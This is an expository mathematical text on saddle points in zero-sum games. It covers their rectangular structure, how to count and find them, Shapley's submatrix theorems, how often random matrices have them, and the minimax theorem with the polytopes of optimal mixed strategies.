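Equilibrium strategies can be swapped exactly when the set S of equilibria is the product A × B. Suppose they can be swapped, and let x be in A and y in B. By definition, x appears in some equilibrium (x,y′) and y in some equilibrium (x′,y). Swapping gives the equilibrium (x,y), so every pair in A × B belongs to S. Conversely, suppose S is a product of two sets. If (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂) belong to S, then x₁ is in the first set and y₂ is in the second, so (x₁,y₂) belongs to S, and so does (x₂,y₁). Nash proved the corresponding statement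 for any number of players by replacing one player's strategy at a time.

In an antagonistic game with a saddle point, A and B are the players' sets of optimal strategies. For M they are {R1,R3} and {C2,C4}, and the saddle points, in bold, are the four places where these rows and columns cross:

| M | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5 | **2** | 3 | **2** |
| **R2** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
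| **R3** | 3 | **2** | 4 | **2** |

The four entries are the corners of a rectangle whose inside and edges contain other numbers. The rows and columns don't have to be adjacent, because the order in which we list a player's strategies has no effect on the game. If we list the optimal ones first, the saddle points move together into one block:

| M, reordered | C2 | C4 | C1 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
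| **R1** | **2** | **2** | 5 | 3 |
| **R3** | **2** | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| **R2** | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Any matrix with a saddle point can be reordered into this form. Every entry in the block equals the value. No entry to the right of the block is smaller than the value, because the optimal rows guarantee at least that much, and no entry below the block is larger, because the optimal columns cap the payoff at the value. The entries in the bottom right corner, here 6 and 0, don't affect whether the pairs in the block are saddle points. In M, we could replace them with any two numbers and still have the same four saddle points. R2 would still contain a 1, so it could not guarantee 2, and C1 and C3 would still contain entries above 2.

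For K(x,y) = x² − y² on the square from −1 to 1, both A and B are {−1, 1}. A table of nine points of the square is enough to see the pattern:

| x² − y² | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 1** | **0** | 1 | **0** |
| **x = 0** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **x = −1** | **0** | 1 | **0** |

So a "rectangle" in this sense can consist of four isolated points. If A were an interval and B two separate numbers, the rectangle would be a pair of parallel line segments, and if both were intervals, it would be an ordinary filled rectangle. It could never be a disc or a slanted line, because neither is a product of two sets.

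Nikol'skii (2015), in *On Some Properties of Nash Equilibrium Points in Two-Person Games*, asks which sets can occur when the payoff function is continuous and each player's strategy set is a closed and bounded set of points in ordinary space. For antagonistic games, the answer is every rectangle A × B whose sides A and B are themselves closed, bounded and non-empty. His construction uses a payoff function of the form

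K(x,y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y),

where f₁ is largest exactly on A and f₂ is smallest exactly on B. Each player's best choice then has nothing to do with the other's, so the saddle points are all the pairs in A × B and no others. The function x² − y² has this form, with f₁(x) = x² and f₂(y) = −y². For any other choice of sides, we can let f₁(x) be minus the distance from x to A, and f₂(y) the distance from y to B.

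Nikol'skii proves that if the two players can have separate continuous payoff functions, every closed, bounded and non-empty set of strategy pairs is the equilibrium set of some game. The set can be a circle, for example, or the diagonal, which is the equilibrium set of the game in which both players want to match numbers. When the players' interests are opposed, only rectangles are possible.

### How many saddle points a matrix can have

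If a matrix has a saddle point, p optimal rows and q optimal columns, then it has exactly p·q saddle points. M has two optimal rows and two optimal columns, so it has 2 · 2 = 4 saddle points. A matrix with three rows and four columns can have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 or 12 saddle points, but not 5, 7, 10 or 11, because none of these is the product of a whole number up to 3 and a whole number up to 4.

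Every permitted number of saddle points occurs. Choose any p rows and q columns, and write 0 wherever a chosen row crosses a chosen column. Write 1 in the rest of each chosen row, −1 in the rest of each chosen column, and 0 everywhere else. Then only the chosen rows guarantee at least 0, and only the chosen columns cap the payoff at 0, so the matrix has exactly p·q saddle points.

A larger matrix can have five saddle points, but only if they all lie in one row or one column, since 5 is prime.

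If two diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle are saddle points, so are the other two, because they are the swapped pairs. Exactly three corners can therefore never be saddle points. Two saddle points on the same side don't imply any others, because they share a strategy and swapping gives back the same two pairs. LaValle (2020) overlooks this case in *Saddle points* when he writes that a game with more than one saddle point must have at least four. His own example, with saddle points at (2,2) and (4,4) and therefore also at (2,4) and (4,2), is correct because the first two differ in both row and column. But deleting R3 from M leaves exactly two saddle points, (R1,C2) and (R1,C4).

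A matrix can have more than one saddle point only if some row or column contains the same number twice. Two saddle points in the same row or column have equal entries. If they are in different rows and columns, each equals the entry where its row meets the other's column. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, describes a matrix with no repeated number in any row or column as "in general position", and relies on its having at most one saddle point in a proof about larger matrices. Such a matrix can still have equal entries in different rows and columns, but these can't produce a second saddle point.

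### Entries that only look like saddle points

It is tempting to turn the theorem around and treat every entry equal to the value as a saddle point. The entry 2 at (R2,C2) has already shown that this is wrong. Runestone Academy tests students on the point with an even smaller matrix:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 2 |

The entry at (Bottom, Left) is a saddle point because it is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, so the value is −1. The entry at (Top, Right) is also −1, but it fails both tests. Player 1 would switch to Bottom to win 2, and Player 2 would switch to Left to win 2.

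An entry is a saddle point only if its row and its column are both optimal. At (R2,C2) the column is optimal but the row isn't, so only Player 2 wants to switch strategies. At (Top, Right) neither is optimal.

With infinitely many strategies, nearly all the pairs whose payoff equals the value may fail to be saddle points. The function x² − y² is 0 along both diagonals of the square, but its only saddle points are the four corners. The function xy is 0 along both axes, but its only saddle point is the origin.

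### Why the players don't have to coordinate

Suppose the players cannot talk to each other. Player 1 has read about the saddle point (R1,C2) of M and chooses R1, while Player 2 has read about (R3,C4) and chooses C4. The result, (R1,C4), is also a saddle point, and Player 1 wins 2, as both expected.

This kind of mismatch is a danger in many other games. *Strictly Competitive Games* uses the Battle of the Sexes as a contrast. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Going to either event together is an equilibrium. If each picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, they spend the evening apart, and both wish they had chosen differently. To avoid this, they need to talk beforehand, rely on habit or make a lucky guess about the other's choice.

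Players of an antagonistic game need none of these. Each can pick any optimal strategy, and neither would gain by proposing one saddle point over another, because they all give the same payoff. The same is true of mixed strategies. As Roughgarden explains, the two players' optimal strategies are the solutions of two separate linear programs, which are optimization problems that computers can solve quickly. If a program has several solutions, it doesn't matter which one a player's computer returns.

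These results assume that players can carry out the strategies they choose. In one of Rubinstein's exercises, Player 1 states a 20-digit number, and Player 2 wins by repeating it correctly. In theory, Player 2 always wins, so every number is optimal for Player 1 and forms a saddle point with Player 2's strategy of repeating whatever Player 1 says. Rubinstein asks his students which player they would rather be and what the model leaves out. Most people would have trouble remembering 20 digits, and a Player 1 who knew this would prefer some numbers to others.

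The players can also choose independently only among optimal strategies, and a best reply to an optimal strategy need not be optimal. If Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will choose C2, all three rows of M look equally good, since Player 1 wins 2 with each. But R2 belongs to no saddle point, and Player 1 wins only 1 with it if Player 2 chooses C4, which is as good a choice for Player 2 as C2. R1 and R3 each guarantee Player 1 at least 2, although Player 1's winnings from the two rows can differ if Player 2 makes a mistake.

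## When a matrix has a saddle point and how to find one

The direct way to find a saddle point is to compute all the row minima and column maxima. If the lower and upper values are equal, any entry where an optimal row crosses an optimal column is a saddle point.

Suppose the matrix has m rows and n columns. Finding the row minima takes m(n − 1) comparisons and finding the column maxima takes n(m − 1). We need m − 1 more to pick the largest row minimum, n − 1 to pick the smallest column maximum, and one to compare the two. The total is 2mn − 1. For M it is 9 + 8 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 23.

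Donald Knuth described several methods for finding a saddle point in 1968. According to *Finding the saddlepoint faster than sorting* (Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues, 2023), they all take a number of steps proportional to n² on the worst n×n matrices. Llewellyn, Tovey and Trick proved in 1988 that no method can do better if the matrix may contain ties.

An n×n matrix with exactly one 1 in each row and column and 0s everywhere else, where n is at least 2, has no saddle point, because every row has minimum 0 and every column has maximum 1. If we change any 1 to 0, its column contains only 0s, and every entry in that column becomes a saddle point. To be sure that there is no saddle point, we therefore have to find the 1 in every column, and in the worst case it is the last entry we look at.

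Choosing the order at random helps only a little, since we still read about half of each column on average. Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint* that every randomized method that succeeds with probability at least 5/6 needs a number of steps proportional to n² on some matrices.

### Finding a strict saddle point without reading every entry

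A strict saddle point is strictly smaller than every other entry in its row and strictly larger than every other entry in its column. A matrix has at most one, and in a large matrix we can find it by reading only a small part of the entries.

In 1991, Bienstock and five co-authors found a method that reads a number of entries proportional to n. Byrne and Vaserstein independently found a similar one. Dallant and colleagues adapted the Bienstock method to find the only value a saddle point could have after reading at most 2n − 1 entries. Their row player minimizes, so this report swaps their rows and columns.

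We start with a list of the n diagonal entries and call the smallest a and the largest b. We then read the entry c in b's row and a's column.

- If c ≤ a, remove b from the list.
- If c ≥ b, remove a.
- If c lies between a and b, remove both and add c.

Each step shortens the list by one. After each step, every row with no entry on the list still contains a number no larger than the smallest on the list, and every column with no entry on the list still contains a number no smaller than the largest. So when only one entry v remains, every row contains a number of at most v, and every column contains a number of at least v. Therefore v lies between the lower and upper values, and if the matrix has a saddle point, v is its value.

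| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| **R2** | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| **R3** | 7 | 1 | 4 |

In this matrix the list starts as 2, 6, 4. The largest is 6, in row R2, and the smallest is 2, in column C1, so we read the entry at (R2,C1), which is 8. Because 8 is above 6, we remove the 2. The largest is still 6, in R2, and the smallest is now 4, in C3. The entry at (R2,C3) is 5, which replaces both the 6 and the 4. After five readings we know that a saddle point, if there is one, has value 5.

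To locate it, we walk through the matrix twice, starting each time from the top left corner. On the first walk, we step right from an entry greater than v and down from any other. On the second, we also step right from an entry equal to v. If there is a strict saddle point, the first walk leaves the matrix at the bottom of its column and the second at the right end of its row. We then check the entry where that column and row cross. In the example, the walks leave below C3 and to the right of R2, so we check the 5 at (R2,C3). This procedure reads at most 8n − 4 entries, which is fewer than 8,000 for a matrix with a million entries.

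Repeatedly finding the smallest and largest entries on the list takes about as long as sorting it, so the running time is proportional to n log n. The earlier method of Llewellyn, Tovey and Trick took about n^1.585 steps, which they had conjectured to be nearly the best possible. The n log n bound from 1991 remained the best known until 2023, when Dallant and colleagues reduced it to n log\* n by dividing the matrix into blocks. Here log\* n is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm before reaching 1 or less, and it is at most 5 for any n up to 2^65,536.

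The 2024 method by Dallant and colleagues takes a number of steps proportional to n, with high probability. If every column contains an entry of at least p, Player 2 cannot guarantee a payoff below p, so a row with any entry less than p cannot contain a saddle point. The method uses random sampling to find a p that eliminates a quarter of the rows, then eliminates a quarter of the columns in the same way. The matrix shrinks so fast that all the rounds together take only a constant multiple of the steps in the first. Dallant (2026), in *An optimal deterministic algorithm for finding a strict saddlepoint*, achieved the same bound without randomness. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because confirming a strict saddle point requires comparing it with the other 2n − 2 entries in its row and column.

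The value is easier to find than the saddle point. If we know that a matrix has a saddle point, the list method gives its value from 2n − 1 entries, even when there are ties.

### Shapley's theorems on submatrices

A 2×2 matrix lacks a saddle point exactly when both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other. Shapley proved in 1964 that every larger matrix without a saddle point contains a 2×2 submatrix without one.

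**Theorem.** If every 2×2 submatrix of a matrix has a saddle point, then so does the matrix.

*Proof.* A submatrix consists of the entries where some chosen rows and columns cross. Let L be the lower value of the matrix, and let j be a column with as few entries above L as possible. Suppose it has k such entries, with k at least 1, and that one of them is in row i. No row guarantees more than L, so row i also has an entry of at most L, say in column j′. Column j′ has at least k entries above L, none of them in row i. Column j has only k − 1 entries above L outside row i. So in some row i′ the entry in column j′ is above L and the entry in column j is not:

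| | j | j′ |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | above L | at most L |
| **i′** | at most L | above L |

This 2×2 submatrix has no saddle point, which contradicts the assumption. Column j therefore has no entry above L, and it holds the payoff to L. The upper value equals the lower value, and the matrix has a saddle point. ∎

Shapley's proof uses the value in mixed strategies instead of the lower value L, and then repeats the argument for rows. With L, the argument is needed only once and mixed strategies are unnecessary.

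The condition holds for every payoff of the form f₁(x) + f₂(y), which Nikol'skii used to construct rectangles. In any 2×2 submatrix of such a game, each player has a choice that is at least as good as the other whatever the opponent does. But a matrix can have a saddle point without meeting the condition. M has four saddle points, but the submatrix formed by rows R1 and R3 and columns C1 and C3, with entries 5, 3, 3 and 4, has none.

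Shapley also showed that any matrix that satisfies the condition and has at least two rows and two columns has a *detached* row or column. A row is detached if its largest entry is no larger than the smallest entry of some other row. A column is detached if its smallest entry is no smaller than the largest entry of some other column. A player can give up a detached strategy without doing worse.

To prove this, let v be the value of the matrix, and transpose it. The diagonals of each 2×2 submatrix keep the same entries, so the new matrix also has a saddle point, with some value w. In the original matrix, some column therefore has no entry below w, and some row has no entry above w. Since v is the value of the original matrix, some column also has no entry above v, and some row has no entry below v.

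If w > v, the column with no entry below w is detached. If w < v, the row with no entry above w is detached. If w = v, the same comparisons work unless the two columns coincide and the two rows coincide. In that case, one row and one column consist entirely of v. If the matrix left after removing both has value at least v, the removed row was detached. Otherwise, the removed column was detached.

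After we delete a detached row or column, the remaining matrix still satisfies the condition, so we can repeat the step until only one row or column is left. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2008), in *Criteria or solvability of bimatrix games based on excluding certain 2×2 subgames*, proved that such games also have no strict improvement cycles, meaning that players who take turns switching to strictly better strategies can never return to their starting pair of strategies.

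Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2008), in *Minimal and local minimal games and game forms*, strengthened Shapley's theorem in another direction. From any matrix without a saddle point that is larger than 2×2, we can delete some row or column without creating one. We can therefore shrink the matrix one line at a time to a 2×2 matrix that still has no saddle point. We can't always choose which 2×2 matrix we reach. Gurvich and Naumova (2023), in *More on discrete convexity*, give this example:

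| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **R2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **R4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top left and bottom right 2×2 blocks both lack a saddle point. We can delete R1, R2, C1 and C2 in any order to reach the bottom right block without creating a saddle point along the way. We can't reach the top left block like this, because deleting R3, R4, C3 or C4 from the full matrix leaves a column of 0s or a row of 1s, which creates a saddle point. When the players' interests are not opposed, a game that has no pure Nash equilibrium but gains one whenever we delete any row or column can be larger than 2×2. According to *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017), such games exist in every square size from 2×2 upward.

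### Larger submatrices and the trouble with ties

Shapley extended his theorem to larger submatrices, but only for matrices in which no row or column contains the same number twice. If, for some fixed r and s that are both at least 2, every r×s submatrix of such a matrix has a saddle point, then the whole matrix has one too.

We only need to show that we can add one column at a time, since the argument for rows is the same. Take a matrix with n ≥ 3 columns, delete each column in turn, and mark the saddle point of what remains. Each marked entry is the largest in its column. If the n marked entries were all in different columns, one of them would be the largest entry of the whole matrix. But it would also be the smallest of at least two different numbers in its row, which is impossible. So two of the deletions give saddle points in the same column. These are the same entry, because a column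 without ties has only one maximum. This entry is the smallest in its row whichever of the two columns we leave out, so it is the smallest in the full row and therefore a saddle point of the whole matrix.

Shapley's counterexample shows that ties can break this argument:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **R2** | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **R3** | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
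| **Column maximum** | 2 | 0 | 3 | |

The lower value is −1 and the upper value is 0, so the matrix has no saddle point. Yet every 3×2 submatrix has one. The saddle point is the 0 at (R2,C2) if we delete C1, the 2 at (R3,C1) if we delete C2, and the 0 at (R1,C2) if we delete C3. Two of these are in column C2, as the proof requires, but they are different entries with the same value. Neither 0 is still the smallest entry in its row when we restore the deleted columns, because R2 contains −2 and R1 contains −1.

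Another sufficient condition applies to symmetric games, in which both players have the same strategies and exchanging their choices reverses the sign of the payoff. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) proves that a finite symmetric game has a pure saddle point if it is quasiconcave, meaning that the entries never fall and then rise going down a column. Rock-paper-scissors violates this condition because its column for scissors is 1, −1, 0. Matching pennies satisfies it, since a column with two entries can't fall and then rise, but the game isn't symmetric in this sense.

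### How rare saddle points are in random matrices

Suppose we fill an m×n matrix with independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. In 1957, A. J. Goldman showed that it has a saddle point with probability

m! n! / (m + n − 1)!,

a result that Cover (1966), in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair*, states with the same conditions.

The derivation starts with a single entry. This entry and the others in its row and column make up m + n − 1 numbers, and all (m + n − 1)! orderings of them are equally likely. The entry is a saddle point if the other m − 1 numbers in its column are all below it and the other n − 1 numbers in its row are all above it, which happens in (m − 1)!(n − 1)! of the orderings. Two saddle points would require a tie, which has probability zero, so we can add the probabilities for all mn entries. The sum is mn(m − 1)!(n − 1)!/(m + n − 1)! = m!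 n!/(m + n − 1)!.

| Size | Probability of a saddle point | Approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2/3 | 67% |
| 3×3 | 3/10 | 30% |
| 3×4 | 1/5 | 20% |
| 5×5 | 5/126 | 4% |
| 10×10 | 5/46,189 | 0.011% |

In *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, Cook (2020) generated 10,000 random 4×3 matrices and found a saddle point in 19.97 per cent of them, compared with the predicted 20 per cent. For large square matrices, the probability is close to 2√π · n^(3/2) / 4ⁿ, so adding one row and one column reduces it to roughly a quarter.

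Of the other numbers in a saddle point's row and column, exactly n − 1 are larger than it and m − 1 are smaller. Given that a saddle point exists, the value of the game therefore has the same distribution as the nth largest of m + n − 1 independent draws. For a square matrix, this is the median of 2n − 1 draws.

Pure equilibria are rare in large random antagonistic games because the players' interests are opposed. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares several kinds of random n×n games. If the two players' payoffs are independent, the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is 1 for every n. If both players receive the same payoff, the expected number is n²/(2n − 1), or about 5.3 when n is 10. In a 10×10 game with shared payoffs, an entry is an equilibrium if it is the largest of the 19 numbers in its row and column.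 In an antagonistic game of the same size, it must be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row, and the chance of this for a given entry is 1 in 923,780.

In large random games, the lower and upper values also tend to be far apart. Cosson and Massoulié (2026) note in *The value of random zero-sum games* that these values are usually poor estimates of the mixed-strategy value, which lies between them.

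The assumption of a continuous distribution matters. If we fill a 2×2 matrix with 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin, only 2 of the 16 possible matrices have no saddle point, so the probability of a saddle point is 7/8 instead of 2/3.

### The shape of the set of matrices with saddle points

We can treat every m×n matrix as a point in a space with mn coordinates. Wyderka's *On the Structure of Two-Person, Finite, Zero-Sum Games* shows that the matrices with saddle points form a closed cone in this space. The set is a cone because multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number preserves saddle points, and it is closed because any limit of matrices with saddle points also has one.

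The cone isn't convex, because the average of two matrices with saddle points may have none. For example, a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in either diagonal position and 0s elsewhere has a saddle point. The average of these two matrices has ½ in both diagonal positions and 0s elsewhere, so it has no saddle point.

Some linear subspaces consist entirely of matrices with a saddle point. Wyderka reports a result of A. I. Sobolev that, for n×n matrices with n ≥ 3, the largest such subspace has dimension (n − 1)² + 1. One example is the set of matrices whose top row and left column entries are all equal, with the other (n − 1)² entries arbitrary. The top left entry is then always a saddle point. For 2×2 matrices, the largest dimension is 3.

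Goldman's formula gives the fraction of directions in the space that lie in the cone, because every direction is equally likely when the entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and the same variance. That fraction is two thirds for 2×2 matrices and about one in 9,238 for 10×10 matrices.

A strict saddle point remains a saddle point after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs, but one with ties may disappear. If we raise the entries of M at (R1,C2) and (R3,C4) from 2 to 2.01, the lower value stays at 2 but the upper value becomes 2.01, and all four saddle points disappear. So we can't find saddle points in a matrix with ties by adding a little noise and then using the faster method for strict ones. Even a unique saddle point can disappear after a small change. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) has only one, at the top left, and it disappears if we lower the entry to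 its right by any small amount.

For a matrix without a saddle point, Wyderka defines the "reserve of non-saddlexity" as its distance from the cone, which is the smallest d such that changing each entry by at most d can create a saddle point. This distance is half the gap between the lower value L and the upper value U, although Wyderka calls it very difficult to calculate in practice. If every entry changes by less than half the gap, L and U each move by less than half the gap, so L stays below U. A change of exactly half the gap is enough. Take a row that guarantees L and a column that caps the payoff at U, and let c = (L + U)/2. Raise every entry in the row that is below c to c, lower every entry in the column that is above c to c, and set the entry where they cross to c. That entry is now a saddle point. In matching pennies the gap is 2, so the distance is 1.

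### Why games with perfect information always have a pure saddle point

The payoff tables of actual games are not random. In some games the rules guarantee a saddle point, however large the table. Suppose we change matching pennies so that Player 2 sees Player 1's coin before choosing. Player 2 now has four strategies, because a strategy must specify a reply to each side of the coin:

| | Always heads | Always tails | Copy | Do the opposite |
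|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Tails** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Copying makes Player 1 lose every time, so both entries in that column are saddle points, and the value is −1.

The new game has perfect information, meaning that the players move one at a time and whoever moves knows everything that has happened so far. Every finite antagonistic game of this kind has a saddle point in pure strategies, and we can find one by backward induction, working back from the end of the game.

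We label each final position with its payoff. We then label each earlier position once all the positions that can come next have labels. If it is Player 1's turn, we use the largest label among those next positions, and if it is Player 2's turn, we use the smallest. If a roll of dice decides what happens next, we use the average of their labels, weighted by the probabilities.

Let w be the label of the starting position. Player 1 can always move to a position with the same label, and Player 2 can never move to a position with a lower one. So if there are no dice, Player 1 can guarantee at least w by always keeping the label the same. Likewise, Player 2 can hold the payoff to at most w by always keeping the label the same. These two strategies form a saddle point. With dice, the guarantees hold for the expected payoff.

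Chess is finite because its rules end the game after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move. It therefore has a value of 1, 0 or −1. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. We can't tell from the proof which of these is true. The theorem doesn't apply to Raghavan's card game because Player 2 has to guess without seeing the card.

Backward induction also takes much less computation than searching the payoff matrix. If Player 2 chooses between two moves at each of 20 positions, the matrix has 2²⁰ columns, more than a million, but backward induction deals with each position only once.

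In the table of such a game, the strategy pairs that lead to a particular final position form a product of two sets, whatever the payoffs are. This is because a pair leads to that position exactly when each player's strategy makes the right choices along the way there. In the modified matching pennies, for example, both coins show heads if Player 1 plays heads and Player 2 plays either "always heads" or "copy".

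Backward induction starts from the last move, but stochastic games, in which play moves at random between states, may go on forever. *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) instead considers the matrix of pure stationary strategies, which choose a move based only on the current state. It shows that every 2×2 submatrix has a saddle point, so the whole matrix has one by Shapley's theorem.

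## Optimal mixed strategies and the shape of the equilibrium set

Most large matrices have no saddle point in pure strategies, but every matrix game has one in mixed strategies. The set of saddle points in pure strategies is a rectangle A × B made up of separate matrix entries. When mixed strategies are allowed, the sides A and B are convex polytopes, either of which can be a single point.

### The minimax theorem and linear programming

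**Theorem (von Neumann, 1928).** In every game where each player has finitely many pure strategies, the lower and upper values in mixed strategies are equal, and each player has a mixed strategy that attains this common value.

To find what a mixed strategy guarantees, we only need to check it against the opponent's pure strategies, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against the pure strategies in it. Player 1 therefore looks for probabilities xᵢ and the largest number u such that x earns at least u against every column. Player 2 looks for probabilities yⱼ and the smallest number w such that every row earns at most w against y. Both problems are linear programs because their objectives and constraints are linear. The proof that follows is the standard one, which *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives in full.

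*Proof.* Adding a constant to every entry adds it to every expected payoff and changes nothing else, so we can assume that all entries aᵢⱼ are positive. Consider two problems:

- Find numbers pᵢ ≥ 0 with the smallest possible sum such that Σᵢ aᵢⱼpᵢ ≥ 1 for every column j.
- Find numbers qⱼ ≥ 0 with the largest possible sum such that Σⱼ aᵢⱼqⱼ ≤ 1 for every row i.

If p and q satisfy these constraints, the sum of q is at most the sum of p, because

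Σⱼ qⱼ ≤ Σⱼ qⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼpᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼqⱼ) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ.

The two problems are a dual pair. By the duality theorem of linear programming, if the constraints of both can be met, then both have optimal solutions, and the two optimal sums are equal. Here q = 0 meets the second set of constraints, and any p with large enough entries meets the first. Let s be the common optimal sum, and put v = 1/s, xᵢ = vpᵢ and yⱼ = vqⱼ. Then x and y are probability distributions, x earns at least v against every column, and y holds every row to at most v. The lower value is therefore at least v and the upper value at most v, so both equal v. ∎

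The hard part is proving the duality theorem, usually with Farkas' lemma. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, then by this lemma some weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, is a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1.

When George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with an impromptu lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem. The minimax theorem follows easily from duality, as the proof above shows. Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem has a gap, because it needs an extra assumption about the solution of a certain game. Von Stengel shows that this assumption alone is strong enough to prove Farkas's lemma, and hence the duality theorem. Ilan Adler repaired the argument in 2013, and von Stengel gives a more direct repair.

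### Each player's optimal strategies form a polytope

Once we know the value v, a list of numbers x is an optimal strategy for Player 1 exactly when

- xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i,
- x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, and
- Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ v for every column j.

With m rows and n columns, there are m + n inequalities and one equation. Their solutions form a convex polytope, which is a point, a segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional body with flat faces. Convexity also follows directly, because any mixture of two strategies that each guarantee v also guarantees v. Player 2's optimal strategies form a polytope for the same reasons. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are optimal, so the equilibrium set is the product A × B of the two polytopes.

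If x and y are optimal, every row with positive probability in x has an expected payoff of exactly v against y. No row can have a payoff above v against y, and the average over the rows in x, weighted by their probabilities, is v, so none of these rows can have a payoff below v. Likewise, x has an expected payoff of exactly v against every column with positive probability in y.

In the matrix M, a mixed strategy of Player 1 has expected payoff 2 − x₂ against C4. The value is 2, so an optimal strategy must have x₂ = 0, and every mixture of R1 and R3 is optimal. When Player 1 plays R1, a mixed strategy of Player 2 gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 2 + 3y₁ + y₃, so Player 2's optimal strategies are the mixtures of C2 and C4. The set of equilibria is therefore a filled square whose corners are the four pure saddle points of M.

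### Matching pennies with a third column

The corners of the set of optimal strategies need not be pure strategies. Suppose Player 2 in matching pennies can also keep the coin hidden and collect ½ from Player 1.

| | Heads | Tails | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −1 | 1 | −½ |
| **Tails** | 1 | −1 | −½ |

If Player 1 plays heads with probability p, the expected payoff is still 1 − 2p against Heads and 2p − 1 against Tails, and −½ against Hide. Without Hide, the guarantee would rise to a peak of 0 at p = ½ and then fall. Hide caps it at −½. The guarantee equals −½ when 1 − 2p ≥ −½ and 2p − 1 ≥ −½, that is, when p is from ¼ to ¾. The value is therefore −½, and every p in that range is optimal.

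Player 2 has no such freedom. An optimal strategy (y₁, y₂, y₃) must satisfy

−y₁ + y₂ − ½y₃ ≤ −½ and y₁ − y₂ − ½y₃ ≤ −½.

Adding the two inequalities gives −y₃ ≤ −1, so y₃ = 1 and Player 2 must always hide the coin. The equilibrium set is the product of Player 1's segment and Player 2's single point, so it is also a segment. It contains no pure saddle point, because p = 0 and p = 1 both lie outside the range.

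We can confirm the value with the two linear programs. If we add 2 to the matrix entries to make them all positive, p = (⅓, ⅓) and q = (0, 0, ⅔) satisfy the constraints and both sum to ⅔, so both are optimal. The value of the shifted game is therefore 3/2, and subtracting 2 gives −½ for the original game.

### A pure and a mixed equilibrium with nothing in common

The second game has a pure saddle point at (R1,C1) and matching pennies in the other two rows and columns.

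| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R2** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **R3** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The value is 0. With the strategy (x₁, x₂, x₃), Player 1 earns x₂ − x₃ against C2 and x₃ − x₂ against C3. If the strategy is optimal, neither payoff can be negative, so x₂ = x₃. Player 1's optimal strategies are therefore (1 − 2t, t, t) with t between 0 and ½. By the same calculation, Player 2's are (1 − 2s, s, s) with s between 0 and ½. Each player's optimal strategies form a segment, and the two segments have the same length, so the equilibrium set is a square with coordinates t and s.

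The pure saddle point is at the corner t = s = 0. At the opposite corner, Player 1 tosses a fair coin between R2 and R3, and Player 2 does the same between C2 and C3. *An Ordinal Minimax Theorem* (Brandt, Brill and Suksompong, 2014) uses this game as an example of two equilibria with no pure strategy in common. The swapped pairs are the other two corners. For instance, if Player 1 plays R1 and Player 2 tosses a fair coin between C2 and C3, every row gives Player 1 an average payoff of 0 and every column gives Player 2 a payoff of exactly 0, so neither gains by switching.

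Someone who looked only at pure strategies would find one corner of this square and conclude that the equilibrium was unique.

### How the dimensions of the two sets are related

Let r be the number of rows that appear with positive probability in at least one optimal strategy, and c the corresponding number of columns. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, proved that

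r − dim A = c − dim B.

A point has dimension 0, a segment 1 and a polygon 2.

| Game | r | dim A | c | dim B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies with Hide | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Game with the square | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The relation holds because a matrix has as many independent rows as independent columns. The proof also uses what Raghavan calls the equalizer theorem. If every optimal strategy of Player 1 earns exactly v against some column, then Player 2 has an optimal strategy that uses that column. So for each column that no optimal strategy of Player 2 uses, Player 1 has an optimal strategy that earns more than v against it. By averaging enough optimal strategies, we get one strategy x that gives positive probability to all r rows and earns more than v against every unused column.

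A small enough change in x keeps all those probabilities positive and all those payoffs above v. The only remaining conditions are that the probabilities add up to 1, the other rows stay at 0, and x earns exactly v against each of the c used columns. Let C be the r×c matrix of used rows and columns, with v subtracted from every entry, and let k be its rank, the number of independent columns. The used columns then impose k independent equations, and the total probability imposes one more, so dim A = r − 1 − k. The same argument for Player 2 gives dim B = c − 1 − k. Both differences in the theorem therefore equal k + 1.

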